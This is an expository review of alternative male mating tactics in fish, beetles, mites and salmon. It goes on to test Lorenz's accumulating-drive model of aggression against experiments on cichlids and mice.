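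Females may provoke a faster response because they eat unguarded eggs. A live female who wanted to spawn would court the male, but the motionless model may have resembled an egg thief. In 31% of the 178 tests, the male did not attack. Ellis and colleagues suspect that these males had no eggs to protect. Researchers could check this by repeating the test at the same nests before and after spawning.

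### Strong males that also sneak

Male three-spined sticklebacks sneak even when they have territories of their own, contrary to a rule of "sneak only if weak". *Should Attractive Males Sneak* describes an experiment in which males were put in pools in groups of eight, some were allowed to build nests, and genetic tests showed who had fathered the eggs. Males with nests sneaked more fertilisations than males without them. Among the males that sneaked, those who fertilised more eggs by courting also fertilised more by sneaking.

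As in red-winged blackbirds, males here sneak in addition to using their usual tactic. Whether sneaking benefits a male depends on what he can gain at a neighbour's nest and what he may lose by leaving his own, and the experimenters varied both. Sneakers fertilised a smaller share of the eggs in pools where dense artificial plants made a neighbour's nest harder to see and reach.

In separate aquariums, the experimenters let males spawn with a female they preferred, with one they did not prefer, or with no female, running 23 tests of each kind. Each male could then watch a neighbour courting. Males with eggs left their nests less often, and for shorter periods, than males without eggs. Males guarding a preferred female's eggs left less often than those guarding an unpreferred female's. The males could not reach the neighbour's nest, so the test measured their interest in sneaking rather than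 actual sneaking. Because the experimenters decided which males received eggs, differences in strength are unlikely to explain the result.

Gross gives other examples of high-status animals that use both tactics. In the damselfish *Stegastes nigricans*, the largest males in a colony have nests and also sneak fertilisations in their neighbours' nests. Preferred male blue tits have partners and also mate with other females. A conditional rule can include such males if it takes account of what each male already has to lose. Researchers must then measure that potential loss separately, or the rule could explain any behaviour after the fact. Strength may even encourage sneaking. Among the sticklebacks with eggs, larger males visited the neighbour's side more often, possibly because they could more easily replace any eggs they lost.

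## Measuring whether each male does best by the tactic he uses

A male may adjust his tactic to his size, his rivals and the eggs in his nest without choosing the tactic that would leave him the most offspring. To test his choice, researchers have to compare the number of offspring he leaves with the number he would have left by using the other tactic. They can't observe the second number, so they usually substitute the offspring of another male of the same size who used the other tactic. But if males follow a conditional rule, such males are scarce, because nearly all large males fight and nearly all small males sneak.

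Suppose that large males fight and average 6 offspring, while small males sneak and average 2. Sneaking is the better tactic for a small male if he would leave only 1 offspring by fighting, but not if he would leave 3, and the averages of 6 and 2 are consistent with both possibilities. Some males of equal size do use different tactics in nature, but they are found near the threshold, and if the threshold is close to the switchpoint, both tactics should yield almost the same number of offspring there. The most informative males are large sneakers and small fighters, which researchers usually have to produce by experiment.

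### Fitness curves in dung beetles

Hunt and Simmons (2001), in *Status-dependent selection in the dimorphic beetle Onthophagus taurus*, published the first measurements of how fitness varies with body size in both forms of a species with alternative tactics. Earlier studies had compared the tactics' average success, which cannot show at what size a male should switch. Hunt and Simmons concluded that their results supported a conditional strategy shaped by status-dependent selection. More than a decade after Gross's review, *Maternal effects on male weaponry* still described their measurements as the only direct ones of this kind.

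According to *Population structure of Phanaeus vindex*, a study of another dung beetle, hornless *O. taurus* males typically outnumber horned males by four to one, and each horned male is about 4.5 times as successful as a hornless one. On those figures, hornless males together father about 47% of the offspring. But hornless males are also smaller, so the ratio of 4.5 combines the effects of tactic and size, which is why the curve matters.

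Because size largely determines whether a male grows horns, the measured curve for hornless males depends mostly on small beetles and the curve for horned males on large ones, with few data on large hornless males or small horned ones. A small horned male would probably sneak badly, because horns slow *O. taurus* males in tunnels. *Horn possession reduces maneuverability in the horn-polyphenic beetle, Onthophagus nigriventris* reports that horns also make males of that related beetle less agile. For a more direct test, researchers could use the hormone treatment that made small *O. taurus* males grow horns, let the treated males compete, and count their offspring, although the hormone might affect more than their horns.

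### Crowding and the value of horns

A male should gain less from guarding a tunnel as more rivals try to enter it. McCullough, Buzatto and Simmons (2018), in *Population density mediates the interaction between pre- and postmating sexual selection*, tested this in *O. taurus*. They filled buckets with moist sand, topped each with a litre of cow dung and added 10, 20 or 40 beetles of each sex, with three buckets at each density. After seven days, they moved each female to her own container to lay eggs. They used DNA to identify the fathers of 1,069 of the 1,298 offspring.

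They calculated selection gradients from these data. A gradient is how much a male's success changes, as a fraction of the average male's success, when one trait increases by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

| Males per bucket | Gradient for testes mass | Gradient for horn length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| 20 | +0.20 | −0.19 |
| 40 | +0.53 | −0.34 |

Only the two gradients in the most crowded buckets differ reliably from zero. In those buckets, a male with testes one standard deviation heavier sired more offspring, by about half the average male's number, while a male with horns one standard deviation longer sired fewer, by about a third of that number. This fits the higher threshold that Moczek and colleagues found in Western Australia, where more than 5,000 adults sometimes crowd into one dung pad.

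Longer horns brought no detectable benefit in the least crowded buckets, contrary to the other half of the prediction. McCullough and colleagues suggest that even ten males were too many for any male to guard a female effectively, since one male at that density mated with as many as eight females. The sample was also small, at 30 males across the three buckets.

The timing of egg laying also complicates the comparison. In the most crowded buckets, the beetles used up the dung so quickly that females made an average of 0.1 brood balls before the researchers moved them, compared with 6.2 in the least crowded. Most females from the crowded buckets therefore laid when no male could guard them, which may have reduced the value of horns. The analysis also pooled horned and hornless males. It measured whether longer horns and heavier testes were advantageous, but did not produce separate payoff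 curves for guarding and sneaking.

### Success after mating

Heavy testes help because a male beetle's sperm often compete with other males' sperm for the same eggs, which biologists call sperm competition. Nearly 80% of the mothers in the buckets had offspring by at least two males, and one clutch had nine fathers. In the simplest model, a "fair raffle", every sperm has the same chance of fertilising an egg. A sneaker who contributes 2 million of the 5 million sperm around a batch of eggs should then fertilise 40% of the eggs.

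Sneakers usually mate with females that have also mated with another male, so theory predicts that they invest more in sperm than fighters do. Dougherty, Skirrow and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Male alternative reproductive tactics and sperm competition* by combining 92 studies of 67 species. They found no consistent difference between the tactics in testes size, amount of sperm or most measures of sperm quality.

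Fish at first seemed to be an exception, because sneakers had larger testes for their size. But most of the fish studies had measured testes weight as a percentage of the weight of the rest of the body. If testes generally grow less than proportionally with body size, small males will score higher on this measure even when they invest no more than expected. Dougherty and colleagues reanalysed 35 comparisons for which they had the original measurements, most of them not of fish. The percentage method gave a significant difference in 25, and a method that properly allows for body size gave one in 11. Without the studies that used percentages, the difference in fish was no longer significant.

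The estimates for testes size and sperm quantity are too uncertain to rule out large differences between tactics. The estimate for sperm quality is more precise, and any overall difference is probably small. One reason the tactics may not differ is that fighters also face sperm competition. Sneakers made up an average of 39% of males in the species for which Dougherty and colleagues found counts.

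Researchers need paternity tests to measure male success, because neither the number of males using a tactic nor their investment in testes and sperm shows how many eggs they fertilise. In the cichlid fish *Lamprologus callipterus*, females spawn inside empty snail shells that large males collect. Dwarf males may make up about half the population, yet in one study they took part in only 5% of spawnings. When they do take part, they can enter the shell and release sperm much closer to the eggs than the large male can.

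### Mites with the wrong tactic for their size

In the mite *Sancassania berlesei*, which Gross calls *Caloglyphus berlesei*, researchers have produced males whose tactic is unusual for their size. Large juveniles tend to become fighters and small ones scramblers, but juveniles also respond to pheromones, chemicals that mites release into the air. High levels of pheromones from a large colony suppress the development of fighters, so an experimenter can change a male's tactic without changing his size.

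In *Fitness consequences of threshold trait expression subject to environmental cues*, Michalczyk, Dudziak and colleagues (2018) used this to produce high-status scramblers and low-status fighters. They then measured how the success of each form changed with body size, status and population size. They used three ranges of population size so they could look for two kinds of switchpoint, one set by a male's own size and the other by the number of mites around him.

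Fighters did worse as population size rose and scramblers did better, so fighters had the advantage in small populations and scramblers had it in large ones. Strong pheromones indicate a large population, and a juvenile that becomes a scrambler in response is therefore developing the tactic that does better there.

Larger males had more offspring, but size helped fighters and scramblers about equally, so the measured payoffs showed no switchpoint, a body size at which the better tactic changes. For example, suppose that a scrambler of size *s*, from 0 to 1, leaves 2 + *s* offspring, and that a fighter of the same size leaves one more in a small population and one fewer in a large population. Every male should then fight in the small population and scramble in the large one, whatever his size. Real males' tactics do depend on their size, and the measured payoffs do not explain why.

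There are at least two possible explanations. The curves may differ by too little for the experiment to detect. Alternatively, the advantage of being large may come before adulthood. If growing fighter legs harms small juveniles more than large ones, as Smallegange's explanation for bulb mites would allow, a small male could do better by becoming a scrambler even though he would have done equally well as an adult fighter. To test this, researchers would have to count the juveniles that die while developing into each form as well as the offspring of those that survive.

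The experiment therefore supported only half of the conditional model. It showed that a male's tactic can depend on his size without his size determining which tactic is better for him. The failure of the other half is more informative than it would be in an ordinary field study, because the experiment included large scramblers and small fighters, which field studies lack.

### Colony size or crowding?

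Large colonies are usually crowded, so either the number of rivals or their closeness could make fighting disadvantageous. Radwan, Łukasiewicz and Twardawa (2014), in *Colony size, but not density, affects survival and mating success*, separated the two factors in *Rhizoglyphus echinopus*, another mite in which pheromones suppress fighters. They first raised juveniles in groups of different sizes and found that fighters and scramblers were about equally common in groups of 6 to 12. They therefore expected the two forms to do about equally well in colonies of eight.

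The researchers then set up colonies of 4, 8 and 32 adults in tubes of different widths, so that the mites were equally crowded in each. Half of the mites were females, and half of the males were fighters. They recorded deaths and matings for 13 days.

| Mites in colony | Number of colonies | Average survival of fighters (days) | Average survival of scramblers (days) | Colonies where one fighter killed his rival or rivals and monopolised the females |
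|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 17 |
| 8 | 20 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 1 |
| 32 | 10 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 0 |

Fighters outlived scramblers only in the smallest colonies, where their mating success relative to scramblers was also highest. In colonies of eight, the two forms survived about equally well, as Radwan and colleagues had expected. Fighters seem to die sooner in larger colonies mainly because they fight one another. On the first day in the colonies of 32, the researchers saw 12 fights, 10 of them between two fighters. If fighters had been equally likely to fight any other male, the proportion would have been about 30%.

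In a second experiment, every colony had eight mites, but the space varied more than eightfold. Crowding had no detectable effect on how well fighters mated relative to scramblers. Fighters survived longer in the most crowded colonies than in the least crowded, the opposite of what Radwan and colleagues had predicted.

However, the smallest colonies also differed from the others in having only two males, a fighter and a scrambler, so a fighter never met another fighter. His advantage may have come from having an unarmed rival, and two fighters in a colony of four might have done much worse. The experiment also did not vary body size separately from tactic, so it cannot help explain the missing size switchpoint in *S. berlesei*.

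Comparing species provides further support. In *S. berlesei* and *R. echinopus*, colony size affects which tactic is better, and juveniles respond to pheromones that indicate colony size. In the bulb mite *R. robini*, Radwan and Klimas earlier found no significant effect of colony size on the relative success of the two forms, and juveniles do not respond to colony size. Three species are too few to establish a rule, but this is the pattern to expect if males evolve to use a cue only where it helps them choose.

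### What fighters cost a population

All these payoffs are measured relative to a male's rivals. A fighter who kills half of his competitors may father a larger share of the next generation even if that generation is smaller. In *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size*, Pandey, Porwal and colleagues (2026) measured how fighters affect population size in *S. berlesei*. They kept 16 populations, half with enough food for about 150 adults and half with enough for about 40. From day 58, they replaced newly emerged males so that some populations had only fighters and the others only scramblers. Starting on day 82, they kept all the populations at 40°C for 90 hours.

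Populations with fighters averaged about 52% fewer adults. If the fighters had killed only one another, there should have been a surplus of females, but females were no more common than in the scrambler populations, and their numbers fell soon after the fighters arrived. Pandey and colleagues infer that the fighters also harmed females. An earlier study had found that fighters killed and ate females when food was short.

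The heat reduced the adult population by about 40% in the large populations with fighters and by less than 1% in the large populations with scramblers. Small populations lost about 42% of their adults, whichever kind of male they had. Afterwards, the populations with scramblers were more likely to return to their earlier size. Those with fighters did not fully recover, even though the large ones grew faster than the large ones with scramblers and females from fighter populations laid about twice as many eggs. Pandey and colleagues attribute the extra eggs to each survivor having more food.

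The experiment may exaggerate the harm. Underfed juveniles rarely become fighters, so the researchers had to bring in better-fed males, which were visibly larger than the residents and may have injured females more. They also followed the populations for only 12 days after the heating, so the ones with fighters might have recovered later.

Fighters in this experiment probably did not reduce the population enough to make fighting advantageous. Even half of a population of 40 is much larger than the colonies of four in which fighters of the related species often monopolised the females.

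### Counting the males that never mate

Males that never mate are easy to miss in the field, which is why Shuster and Wade argue that studies often overstate the average success of fighters. In a laboratory, researchers can count every male they put into a colony.

Suppose that a population has 100 fighters and 25 sneakers:

| Tactic | Males | Males that mate | Total matings | Matings per successful male | Matings per male |
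|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 100 | 20 | 80 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Sneaker | 25 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.8 |

A researcher who records only the males that mate will conclude that fighters do twice as well, although the average male gains the same from either tactic. The error can be large even without alternative tactics. Shuster describes 100 males and 100 females that mate at random, with each female mating once. The males average one mate each, but the average rises to 1.56 if the researcher leaves out the males that did not mate.

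The same reasoning explains how a sneaker can do much worse than the male he steals from and still do as well as the average conventional male. If the sexes are equal in number and each successful conventional male has five females, a sneaker who fertilises a fifth of the eggs in one group gains the equivalent of one female and leaves the guarding male with the equivalent of four. Before sneakers appeared, conventional males also averaged one female each, counting those that had none.

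To find out whether this error affects published results, Shuster examined 13 field studies of conditional tactics. Eight concluded that the alternative males did worse, and none of these had counted the males without mates. The other five took such males into account and found equal success. Shuster acknowledges that the list is incomplete, and four of the eight studies concern the same species of bee. If that bee is counted only once, the probability of a pattern this extreme arising by chance is still only about 0.008. The species differ in many other ways, so the association does not prove that omitting the unmated males caused the difference in results.

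One of the five studies, of green treefrogs, shows how counting the males that failed to mate can change the comparison between tactics. Over three years, 50 of 466 callers and 7 of 57 satellites mated, or 11% of callers and 12% of satellites. With so few satellites, their true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 6% to 23%. The result also doesn't show that a satellite would have had an 11% chance of mating if he had called, because satellites tend to be in poorer condition and he might have done worse than the average caller.

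The objection is sound as a criticism of field methods, and average success means little unless researchers count unsuccessful males of both kinds. Shuster and Wade go further and argue that frequency-dependent selection should make the tactics equally successful on average even when males follow a conditional rule. In *The status of the conditional evolutionarily stable strategy*, Tomkins and Hazel reply that a conditional rule can persist whether or not the averages are equal, as long as the cue is more reliable than chance and a different tactic works best in each of two environments.

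Shuster answers with an example in which two environments are equally common. Sneaking yields 0.5 in both, while fighting yields 0.25 in the first and 0.75 in the second. If half of the males in each environment use each tactic, both tactics average 0.5. But half of the males are then using the tactic that does worse in their environment, and Shuster accepts that selection will make their rules rare. Nearly every male will then sneak in the first environment and fight in the second. Sneakers will average 0.5 and fighters 0.75, and no other rule would do better. Shuster's example therefore supports Tomkins and Hazel on the theory, although Shuster and Wade are right about the counting.

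### Salmon that sneak because they grew well

Sneakers need not be the less successful males. In coho salmon, small males called jacks return from the sea to breed about a year before the rest and sneak matings. The larger males, called hooknoses, fight for females. A jack was probably one of the faster-growing juveniles, even though he looks like the weaker male on the spawning ground. Shuster also cites salmon as animals in which rapid growth leads males to mature early.

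Faster-growing juveniles tend to become jacks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if jacks were simply the males that could not become good fighters. The pattern makes sense if these juveniles gain more by breeding early, since a male who stays at sea for another year may die before he breeds. Suppose that 10% of future jacks and 5% of future hooknoses survive to spawn, and that a surviving jack fathers 60 offspring and a surviving hooknose 100. A juvenile then gains an average of 6 offspring by becoming a jack and 5 by becoming a hooknose, although an observer at the stream, who sees only the survivors, would find hooknoses doing better.

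Gross could infer from the conditional model that jacks may have the higher average success. If faster growth improves a male's prospects under either tactic, males above the switchpoint should do better than a male at it, and males below should do worse. The tactic that faster-growing males adopt will then have the higher average. But this inference assumes that each juvenile adopts the tactic that will bring him more success, which still needs testing. Researchers would have to follow both kinds of male from the juvenile stage and use paternity tests to count their offspring.

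### Bluegill sunfish and the search for equal payoffs

One of the best-known attempts to show that two tactics are equally successful used bluegill sunfish. Large males build nests and care for the eggs. Smaller males, called cuckolders, mature years earlier and release sperm over the eggs in other males' nests, first as sneakers and later as female mimics.

In 1980, Gross and the biologist Eric Charnov set out a condition for the two tactics to be equally successful. Let *q* be the proportion of young males that will become cuckolders and *h* the proportion of eggs that cuckolders fertilise. Every egg has one father, so a cuckolder's average success is proportional to *h*/*q* and a nesting male's to (1 − *h*)/(1 − *q*). The two are equal only when *h* = *q*. If 20% of young males become cuckolders, for example, the tactics are equally successful only if cuckolders fertilise 20% of the eggs.

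This method avoids the error that Shuster and Wade describe, because *q* includes males that die young or never mate. But it works only if researchers measure *q* among young males. Suppose that 20 of 100 young males become cuckolders and 10 of these survive to breed, while 80 take the nesting route and 16 survive. Cuckolders make up 38% of the males that ever breed. If they fertilise 20% of the eggs, they do as well as nesting males, because they were 20% of the young males. A researcher who used 38% for *q* would wrongly conclude that they do worse.

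The other quantity is just as hard to measure, since seeing a cuckolder enter a nest does not show how many eggs he fertilised. Even an accurate match between *h* and *q* could be a coincidence, and Gross gives the same caution about equal success in general. Dougherty and colleagues write that there are very few robust examples of tactics that frequency-dependent selection keeps equally successful.

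Equal average success for the two routes in bluegills would also not show that each male had taken the better one for him. A young male likely to grow large might do best by nesting and a slower-growing one by sneaking, or both might do equally well by either route. To tell which is true, researchers would have to change which route young males of the same size and growth rate take, as the pheromones did for mites, and then count the offspring of every male, including those that die before breeding.

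## Testing for an aggressive drive

A male could be using the best tactic for his size and still fight because an urge has built up inside him. Counting offspring can't rule this out, because it measures what a male gains by fighting, not what starts the fight. Konrad Lorenz thought that fights in fish, geese and people start largely from such an internal urge.

### Lorenz's reservoir

In a 1950 essay on innate behaviour, Lorenz pictured motivation as a tank of water. Water runs in steadily from a tap. A spring holds the outlet valve shut, and weights hanging from the valve pull against the spring. The water stands for energy that can power only one kind of behaviour, such as fighting, and the weights stand for the stimuli that trigger it. When the water pressure and the pull of the weights are together strong enough, the valve opens and the animal acts, after which the tank must refill.

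Suppose that the pressure starts at zero after a fight and rises by one unit a day, and that the valve opens when pressure and pull add up to 10. A rival male supplies a pull of 8 and a half-grown fish a pull of 3, so the male will attack a rival after two days and a half-grown fish after seven. After ten days he will attack with no target at all. Lorenz called behaviour without a target vacuum activity. His best-known example involved hunting rather than fighting. A tame starling went through the motions of catching, killing and swallowing flies in a room that had none. Lorenz also expected an animal to look for an outlet as the pressure rose.

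Lorenz (1963), in *On Aggression*, applied these ideas to fighting. He thought fighting was useful because it spaces out territorial animals, favours the strongest rivals and protects the young, according to a review of *On Aggression* (1967) in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. But he also held that the urge to fight builds up whether or not an animal has anything to fight about, and that it becomes dangerous when it has no outlet.

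Lorenz's evidence included cichlids, a family of fishes in which pairs defend a territory. When one pair forms in a crowded aquarium, it attacks all the other fish. If the owner removes the victims, the male kills his mate within a few days. Lorenz's remedy was a larger tank with a glass partition and a pair on each side, so that each fish could threaten a neighbour. When weed grew over the glass, the males began to mistreat their mates, and they stopped once the glass was cleaned.

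These are an aquarium keeper's observations, without counts or a comparison group. They show that a male's treatment of his mate can depend on whether he sees a rival, but an urge that builds up is only one possible explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

In Lorenz's model, aggression depends partly on stimuli, so the model is consistent with a male attacking weak rivals and avoiding strong ones. A natterjack toad that attacks a loudspeaker playing high-pitched calls and swims away from one playing deep calls is therefore not evidence against it. The model's predictions differ most clearly from those of a condition-dependent strategy when time passes and nothing else changes.

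| Change | Accumulating drive | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a fight, other things equal | The male becomes readier to attack, and eventually attacks weak targets or none | No change, unless the gap tells him something about his rivals |
| A fight has just ended | He is less ready to attack, whether he won or lost | The effect depends on the result and on any injury |
| Fighting stops paying | The urge keeps building and must find some outlet | He fights less once he can detect the change |
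| His rivals become stronger than he is | He may avoid them, but the urge remains and may turn on others | He fights less and uses another tactic if he has one |

The conditional rule makes less definite predictions. A male might take a long gap between fights as a sign that few rivals are nearby, which could make him less aggressive. The gap might also give him time to recover his strength, which could make him more aggressive. A deprivation experiment is therefore a much stronger test of Lorenz's theory than of the conditional rule.

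### Cichlids that calm down when alone

Walter Heiligenberg, who had worked at Lorenz's institute at Seewiesen, tested the effect of deprivation on cichlids. For *Aggressiveness as a function of external stimulation*, Heiligenberg and Kramer (1972) kept males away from other adults of their species for several weeks and measured each male's readiness to attack by how often he attacked small blinded fish in his tank. The attacks fell to a very low level, although on Lorenz's theory they should have become more frequent.

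Renewed contact with adults restored a male's readiness within a few days. Dummies resembling a territorial male also restored it when the researchers presented them repeatedly on ten successive days. After the presentations ended, the extra readiness halved every seven days, so about a quarter of it should have remained after two weeks and about 6% after four.

Attacks on the small fish were the measure of aggression, and they became rarer. If an urge had been building up with no better outlet, the males should have attacked these fish more each week. Someone defending Lorenz might suggest that the males had been discharging their aggression on the small fish all along, but the decline in attacks counts against this.

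The effects of the dummies are as hard for the theory to explain as the effects of isolation. In Lorenz's tank model, the sight of a rival helps to open the valve but adds no water, yet repeated sightings raised these males' readiness to attack for days afterwards. Earlier experiments that Heiligenberg supervised, on the African cichlid *Haplochromis burtoni*, show how specific such effects can be. A dummy with the vertical head marking of a territorial male raised the attack rate by 2.79 bites a minute, while one with only the orange patch above the fin lowered it by 1.77. A dummy with both raised it by 1.08, very close to the sum of the two effects. Lorenz's model has no way for a stimulus to lower the readiness to attack without a fight.

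A slowly fading readiness to attack could also explain what Lorenz saw in his aquarium. A male who has been threatening a neighbour for weeks will still be ready to attack when weed hides the neighbour, and the only adult left within reach is his mate, who can't leave the tank. An accumulating drive and a fading readiness both predict attacks on her in the first few days. After that, the attacks should keep increasing if an urge is building up, but die away over a few weeks if the male is slowly calming down. Someone could test this by covering the glass and counting the attacks each day, with the female behind a separate screen for safety. The seven-day half-time may not hold for every cichlid, but whether the attacks increase or decrease would help distinguish the two explanations in any species.

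### What isolation changes besides fighting

In mice, isolation often has the opposite effect. *Chronic ingestion of soy peptide supplementation reduces aggressive behavior* treats aggression as a consequence of isolating young mice. Four weeks after isolation began, the experimenters put each mouse in a neutral cage with an unfamiliar one for ten minutes. An observer who did not know the treatments distinguished between ordinary exploration, chasing and mounting, and sustained biting.

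Lorenz would have expected the greater aggression after isolation, but it seems more likely that growing up alone altered the animals' development. An isolated young mouse goes without warmth, play, grooming and the experience of losing to a stronger animal, and missing any of these could affect how it later treats a stranger. The same isolation also produced abnormal fear memories, which an unspent urge to fight would not explain.

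A better experiment would deprive males only of fighting. Researchers could house adult males with companions they do not attack, let each have one fight of fixed length, and then wait 1, 7 or 28 days before introducing an opponent of standard size. The males would need to be the same age and weight at the final test. If the males that had waited longest attacked soonest, and also attacked weaker substitutes, the result would support Lorenz's theory in a way that isolation alone cannot.

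### Hinde's criticism of energy models

Other critics, including the ethologist Robert Hinde, objected to the tank model itself. In essays on the concept of drive (1956) and on energy models of motivation (1960), Hinde argued that such models encourage people to mistake a metaphor for a discovery. An animal uses physical energy when it fights, but that energy comes from food and can power any behaviour. Nobody had found a separate store that only fighting could empty, and the fact that a tank model fits some of the behaviour is not evidence that the brain contains anything like a tank.

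Hinde also questioned the tank model's explanation of why behaviour stops, which is that the animal has used up its energy. Studies in the 1950s showed that many sequences of behaviour end when the animal meets a particular stimulus, however much effort it has spent. A bird fleeing from a hawk stops when it reaches cover, and would be less likely to survive if it stopped only when its urge to flee ran out. Similarly, a male may stop fighting because his opponent has gone. If the opponent comes back a minute later, the male can often attack at once, which would be unexpected if he had just used up his energy.

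The strength of a drive is also hard to measure independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If we infer a strong urge from an attack and a weak one from the lack of an attack, no observation could contradict the theory. Measuring the urge in several ways would help, but the measures should then rise and fall together, and they often don't. Nesting corkwing wrasse, for example, attacked a model of a female sooner than a model of a male, but did not bite it more often. A single level of aggressive energy would not account for both results.

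Scott (1968), in *That Old-Time Aggression*, compared the physiology of fighting with that of hunger. An animal that goes without food undergoes internal changes, such as a fall in blood sugar, that make it seek a meal. Scott knew of no corresponding change in an animal that goes without fighting. He also doubted that natural selection would favour one, since an animal must eat to survive, but an internal pressure to fight would make it risk injury even when it had no reason to fight.

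The argument from selection is strong but not decisive, since a spontaneous urge to fight might survive if fights did males little harm or if males who went looking for rivals won more territory. Hinde's objections are also limited, because they count against a stored energy that fighting uses up but don't rule out internal states that make animals more or less ready to fight. The cichlids clearly had such a state, because two males could respond very differently to the same small fish depending on what each had seen the week before.

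### Mice that work for the chance to attack

The best modern evidence for something like Lorenz's urge comes from mice that will work to get a fight. *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* describes the method in detail, using a laboratory stock whose males are often aggressive. The researchers first put an intruder into each male's home cage for ten minutes on three consecutive days to see which males attacked. In the main task, a light comes on and a lever slides out ten seconds later. If the male presses it, a tone sounds, a door opens, and the experimenter guides another male in. The resident gets up to 12 two-minute trials a day.

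Presses on a second lever that does nothing show whether the male is generally active, and visits to an empty food port show whether he is looking for food. In a comparison group, intruders arrive whether or not the male has pressed the first lever.

The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2017) describes an experiment of this kind by Sam Golden and colleagues, who borrowed their tests from research on addiction. Besides counting lever presses for a younger, weaker opponent, they measured how many presses a male would make for a single fight, whether he preferred a fight to another reward, whether he stopped when pressing brought punishment, and whether he returned to the lever after a period without fights. About 19% of the males worked hard for fights, seldom chose the other reward, kept pressing despite punishment and readily relapsed.

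Many of the other males would press for an opponent without showing the whole compulsive pattern, and some males of this stock do not attack intruders at all. Golden had earlier found that aggressive males come to prefer a place where they have fought a submissive mouse, while non-aggressive males come to avoid a place where they have met one. The 19% is a share of one laboratory stock, and the statistical method that produced it sorts animals into groups even when they differ only by degree, so it is not a reliable estimate of the proportion of naturally compulsive fighters in wild mice, let alone in other species.

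A male may also press a lever for access to another mouse because he wants company. In *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice*, Lee, Venniro and colleagues (2024) trained males of the same stock to press for food and for time with a familiar cagemate, then tested their motivation to seek company after 15 days alone. An increase in lever-pressing after isolation could reflect a wish for company. Researchers have to observe what the male does when the door opens before they can attribute the increase to aggression.

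### The brain circuits involved

NIDA also describes a later experiment in which Golden and colleagues looked for the cells that make males seek fights. They focused on the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn about and pursue many kinds of reward. Some of its neurons carry one type of receptor for the chemical messenger dopamine, and others carry a second type. Males pressed less for opponents when the researchers suppressed neurons with the first type, but not when they suppressed neurons with the second.

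Seeking a fight and carrying it out depend on partly different circuits. *A critical role for cortical amygdala circuitry in shaping social encounters* examines a region that processes the smell of other animals. Mice had 8 chances a day for 16 days to press for access to a subordinate of their own sex. Suppressing certain cells in the region made aggressive males attack less and investigate the other mouse more, but did not reduce how rewarding they found social encounters. This result would be surprising if a single pool of energy powered both the search for a fight and the attack.

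Those cells send signals to the hypothalamus, where neurons can set off an attack directly. In 2011, Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to activate neurons in one part of it, and male mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Because the experimenters supplied the activation, the result does not show that it builds up by itself in a male who hasn't fought, although the attacks look like Lorenz's attack on a weak stimulus. Later recordings from Anderson's laboratory found that activity in the same area climbs as an encounter escalates and persists for a while after the intruder has gone. Like the readiness of Heiligenberg's cichlids, this is a lasting internal state triggered by a rival.

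### Why a reward is not an accumulating urge

An animal finds something rewarding if it will learn to work for it. But its urge to get that reward does not necessarily grow the longer it goes without it. People will pay to hear music, for example, but someone who has never been to a concert does not feel a growing need to attend one.

In Lorenz's model, a fight discharges a built-up urge, so a male should be less interested in fighting afterwards. If winning is rewarding, he should become keener as he learns what a fight is like. *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems* compares the condition of male mice after repeated victories to addiction, which fits a learned reward much better than a discharged urge. Both processes could operate on different timescales, with a male briefly sated after each fight but keener from week to week. Comparing his responses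 across successive trials within a day could reveal the short-term effect. If fights discharge an urge, he should press quickly for his first opponent and slowly, or not at all, for his twelfth.

Relapse is harder to interpret, because an urge that grows during deprivation need not be innate. A male who goes back to the lever after two weeks without fights seems to have an urge that has survived deprivation and perhaps grown. But rats trained to take cocaine also seek it more after a few weeks without it than after one day, and their craving depends on having had the drug. The decisive test would use males that have never fought. Lorenz's theory predicts that they too become readier to attack as the weeks pass, while there is no reason to expect this if fighting is a learned reward.

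The opponents in Golden's experiments also matter, because they were mice that the resident could beat at little risk to himself. A male who finds such fights rewarding may be following a conditional rule, "attack when you are likely to win", motivated by the pleasure of winning. Researchers could test this by using a larger, experienced fighter as the opponent. If the male keeps pressing the lever after several defeats, his motivation to fight does not depend on his relative strength.

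### Whether a rule and a drive compete

Lorenz explained why asking what a behaviour is for is compatible with asking what causes it. He imagined driving to a lecture and thinking about how well his car served the purpose, until the engine died. The purpose of the journey could not restart the engine. "Aims or goals are not causes", as he put it, but nobody would understand a car, or a cat's claws, without knowing what they were for.

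Biologists call the answer to the first question functional and the second mechanistic. The payoffs on either side of the switchpoint explain the function of a conditional rule for fighting. A motivational state that rises when a male is strong and his rivals are weak could be the mechanism that carries out the rule, just as hunger carries out the rule "eat when energy is low".

If the drive builds up regardless of conditions, however, the time since a male's last fight affects his behaviour even when it doesn't affect the payoff of fighting. A description of his rule that leaves out this time will then make wrong predictions. Adding "and attack anyway after ten days" could correct the rule. It would still be a policy in the formal sense, since it assigns an action to each situation and history, but payoffs would not explain the added clause.

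A mechanism that serves a conditional rule can still make an animal behave in ways that we would not predict from payoffs alone. A cichlid whose rivals have all disappeared no longer benefits from fighting, so he should calm down. But with a half-time of seven days, he will still have about 74% of his extra readiness to fight after three days and half of it after a week, and he may bite fish that are no threat to him. To predict how long he will take to calm down, we need to know the mechanism of his aggression as well as its function.

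Attacks that continue after they stop benefiting the male are not enough to establish an accumulating drive. If an aggressive state is fading slowly, the attacks should decline steadily and not return. If the male is still responding to an outdated cue, removing the cue should stop the attacks. If a drive is accumulating, removing the rival and the cue should only delay the next attack or change its target, and each attack should be followed by a lull while the drive builds up again.

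The compulsive mice don't yet clearly fit any of these patterns. They kept seeking fights even when pressing a lever for them brought punishment, which is a serious problem for the idea that aggression always follows its payoff. But a male who values a fight highly may accept considerable punishment to get one, and this punishment is nothing like the drawbacks of fighting that shaped the behaviour of wild mice. The result shows that motivation to fight can be strong and hard to suppress, but not that it grows when a male is left in peace.

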